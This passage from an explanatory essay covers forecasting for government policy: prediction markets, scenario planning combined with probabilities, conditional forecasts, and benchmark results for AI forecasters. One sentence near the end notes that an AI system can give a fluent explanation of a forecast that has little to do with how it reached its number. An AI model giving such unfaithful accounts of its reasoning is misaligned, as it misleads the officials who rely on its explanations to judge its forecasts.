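The smaller claim is still useful to a government. When both groups used prediction markets, volunteers relying on public information did about as well as analysts with access to classified information, so that access seems to have helped less than expected on these questions. It might help much more on others, such as whether a particular army unit has orders to move. If aggregation explains much of the difference, an intelligence agency could get some of the benefit by collecting its own analysts' probabilities and combining them well, without replacing anyone.

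### Adding probabilities to scenarios

Devlen uses both forecasting and strategic foresight. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, Thomas Scherer's review for fp21, a think tank that studies how foreign policy is made, found good evidence for forecasting by human judgment but little for foresight methods. It warned that some of the methods on offer may be "snake oil".

Foresight is harder to test because its purpose is different. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Standing Panel News* (2016) points out that its benefits, such as noticing change sooner, are indirect and difficult to measure. A scenario can be useful even if it never happens, for example by leading officials to store medicines that they later need in another emergency, so almost any exercise can be called a success afterwards. A fairer test would be to assign some departments to a scenario exercise at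 random and then compare how well all of them coped with later surprises, though this would take years and a good deal of cooperation.

One response is to attach forecasts to the scenarios. In an autumn 2020 article summarised in Good Judgment's *A Better Crystal Ball*, Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed imagining a range of futures and then using forecasts to monitor which is becoming more likely. Devlen published his post on "probabilistic foresight" that same autumn. More recently, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, described a related method, developed by the research organisation RAND and Metaculus, that combines scenario planning with crowdsourced forecasts.

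Here is how the general idea could work for Canada, with invented numbers. Planners describe three futures for trade with the United States over five years and judge stable trade to be 60% likely, constant disputes 30% and a rupture 10%. They then look for an early event that would help to tell these futures apart, such as a new US tariff on a major Canadian export before the end of the year. They think it has a 10% chance if trade is heading for stability, 40% if it is heading for disputes and 80% if it is heading for a rupture. The overall chance of the tariff is

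0.60 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.26.

If the tariff comes, the chance of a rupture rises to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%. The chance of stable trade falls to 23%, and constant disputes become the most likely future at 46%. If the year ends without a tariff, the chance of a rupture falls to about 3%.

The 26% forecast can be scored at the end of the year, long before anyone knows which five-year future has arrived. With a few dozen such questions, planners could also find out whether they understand the early signs as well as they think. But the method needs futures that don't overlap and together cover every possibility, whereas scenario writers usually want a few vivid stories. The probabilities given to the tariff under each future are also judgments, and a good score on the tariff question doesn't prove them right. Agachi and her co-authors call their approach exploratory.

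### Whether officials use the forecasts

Even accurate forecasts may not be what officials need most. The Institute for Progress quotes the superforecaster Michael Story on Britain's response to COVID-19. Story reports that Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, said some of the most useful material he received and circulated in government was qualitative explanation rather than forecasting. Cummings's view carries some weight because he had publicly promoted superforecasting.

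A minister who hears that hospitals have an 80% chance of running out of beds within a month knows the problem is urgent, but still needs to know what is filling the beds and what would slow it down.

The usual reply is that explanations contain forecasts. An adviser who explains that closing schools will slow an epidemic is predicting what will happen when they close, and fp21 makes the same point about every policy proposal. Officials in a crisis hear several plausible explanations at once, and a record of scored forecasts would give them some idea of whose understanding has been accurate before. This is a good reply, but it depends on scoring forecasts before the crisis. Most forecasts take weeks or months to resolve, so a government that starts when the crisis begins will get the results too late.

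Dan Spokojny (2023), a former US diplomat who founded fp21, doubts in *Forecasting in Policymaking* that more precision will by itself change what policymakers believe, and he looks for ways to build forecasting into the policy process. An official who already thinks an invasion is likely may do nothing differently on hearing that the chance is 72%. Devlen and many others gave high probabilities of a Russian attack on Ukraine in February 2022, and the US government was publicly warning of one, but the harder question for most governments was what to do about it.

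That question calls for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an attack if allies send weapons and the chance if they don't. Spokojny cites a speech in which President Biden said that the world would "surely face worse consequences" if the United States stood by while Russia attacked Ukraine. Biden was comparing two possible futures, only one of which anyone could observe.

Forecasting platforms can ask both questions and cancel the one whose condition isn't met, but the answers are easy to misread. Suppose forecasters give a 40% chance of an attack if the allies send weapons and 20% if they don't. The chance may be higher with the weapons because the allies are likely to send them only if their spies have seen troops preparing to move, not because the weapons would provoke an attack. A minister could therefore make the wrong decision even if both forecasts were perfectly calibrated,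 and would need the explanation that Cummings wanted in order to use the numbers.

### Artificial intelligence as a forecaster

Governments can now also get forecasts from AI models. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, regularly tests these models on new questions about events that have not yet happened, so they can't have learned the answers in training. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. ForecastBench counts the squared error only once, so these scores equal 0.162 and 0.202 on the tournament's scale. A forecaster could earn the same scores by always giving the right answer a probability of 72% and 68%, respectively.

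GPT-4, released in 2023, had scored 0.131. The institute estimated that if progress continued at the same rate, models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028. The comparison is somewhat indirect because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the institute adjusted later scores for difficulty. Competitions in which people and machines answer the same questions at the same time also suggest that machines are catching up with skilled human forecasters. In the summer of 2025, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth in a Metaculus tournament with several hundred entrants.

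Harvard Kennedy School's *How Should Policymakers Use Forecasting* (2026) reports that Tetlock and Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed how close AI had come to the best human forecasters at a conference in June 2026. Models have kept improving since then. A government choosing between human and AI forecasters should now expect the best systems to be at least close to superforecasters on short, well-defined questions, and possibly ahead of them.

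The most obvious change with AI is that a government can forecast many more questions. A team of superforecasters can follow perhaps a few dozen closely, while a model can update thousands every morning. In his 2022 article, Devlen wanted Canada to monitor US executive, legislative and judicial developments that might affect its interests. With AI, officials could put a probability on every relevant bill, court case and tariff threat, and ask people to examine the few that looked worrying.

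Large numbers of questions would also make small probabilities easier to check. If a system gives 2% to a thousand unrelated events, about twenty should happen, and if fifty do, the system was badly overconfident. This check would still be only indirect evidence about its forecast for something like an American civil war, since most of the events would be much more ordinary.

The need for secrecy may also favour machines, because an agency can run a model on its own classified network and give it reports that outside forecasters could never see. The agency would have to test whether this improves the forecasts, since classified information seemed to help analysts little in the earlier comparison.

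Combining several models is likely to help less than combining several people. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who work independently. The tournament's formula could therefore make the models' combined forecast too extreme. So human forecasters may be worth keeping even if each is less accurate than the best model, provided their errors are different.

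Officials will also want an AI system to explain its forecasts, but it can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its number. People do this too, but an official can get to know an analyst over several years. The sensible way to choose among analysts, superforecasters and AI systems is to give them the same live questions for a year, record every answer and compare the scores, including those for the three groups' combined forecasts. The questions should come from the officials who make the decisions, because other questions may not show who is best at forecasting what the government needs to know.
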